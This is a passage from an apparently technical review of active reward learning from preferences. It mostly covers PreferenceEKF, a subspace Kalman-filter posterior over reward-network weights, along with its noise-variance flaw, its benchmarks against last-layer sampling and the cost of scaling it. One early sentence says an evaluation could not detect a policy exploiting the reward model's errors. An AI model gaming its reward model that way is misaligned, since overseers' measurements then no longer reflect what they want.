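and extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested. Going from a 10-fold saving at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million requires the exponent $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

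In these experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, supplied the preference labels, which were sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities. The same model scored the final policies. The labels therefore followed the assumed choice model exactly, and the evaluation could not reveal whether a policy had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Filtering in a subspace of all the weights

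Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let every layer vary but only in a few directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes the weights of the whole network as

$$\theta = \theta_* + P c,$$

where $\theta_*$ is a trained starting point, $P$ is a fixed matrix with 200 columns, and $c$ holds 200 coordinates. The posterior is a Gaussian over $c$, so its covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries. To find the directions, they train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, save its weights along the way, and take the main directions in which these weights varied. Random directions worked about as well or better once there were enough of them.

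The posterior is updated by an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. For each new comparison, let $p$ be the predicted probability that the first option wins, $h$ the gradient of $p$ with respect to $c$, and $y$ the label. With mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and noise variance $v$, the update is

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\Sigma h\,(y-p)}{h^\top\Sigma h + v}, \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - \frac{\Sigma h h^\top \Sigma}{h^\top \Sigma h + v}.$$

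The filter also adds a little variance before each update, so its uncertainty never falls to zero. It uses each comparison only once. The columns of $P$ stay fixed, so the coordinates keep the same meaning as the network trains, which avoids much of the feature drift that affects neural-linear agents.

The fixed noise variance distorts the width of the posterior. Zhou and Biyik set $v$ to 0.07 for every comparison, but the variance of a yes-or-no label is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds. The filter therefore treats an evenly matched comparison as 3.6 times as informative as it is under the Bradley–Terry model, and twice that if both options' probabilities enter as separate measurements, as the appendix describes. The filter gives a comparison too little weight once the predicted winner's probability exceeds about 0.92, or 0.96 with both measurements.

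### Comparison with last-layer sampling

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking, twirling a pen and moving through a maze. The reward network had two layers of 64 units, and each method could request 60 comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. One baseline trained the body as usual and sampled the last layer's weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo, much as Bayesian REX does.

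PreferenceEKF learned faster per label than a deep ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation over the whole network. Its advantage over last-layer sampling was small and not statistically significant ($p = 0.064$), so including directions from every layer did not clearly improve accuracy over a posterior on the last layer alone.

The difference in running time was much larger, at 12 minutes against 780 for the last-layer method. But the last-layer method retrained the network and ran a long sampling chain after every label. A Laplace posterior over the last layer would need only a 64-by-64 matrix, but Zhou and Biyik did not include one. The speed advantage over this form of sampling is therefore little evidence about last-layer methods in general.

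Choosing queries by expected information gain did not significantly improve PreferenceEKF over random queries ($p = 0.077$), though it did help last-layer sampling. With labels from many human annotators, active selection did not help any method. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly whichever method produced the reward model.

Scaling the method to language models would be difficult. For a body with two billion weights, storing $P$ with 200 columns in single precision would take 1.6 terabytes, although a program could regenerate random directions when needed. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models that large. In their image experiments, they fine-tuned a pretrained body, froze it, and applied the filter only to the weights of the reward head.
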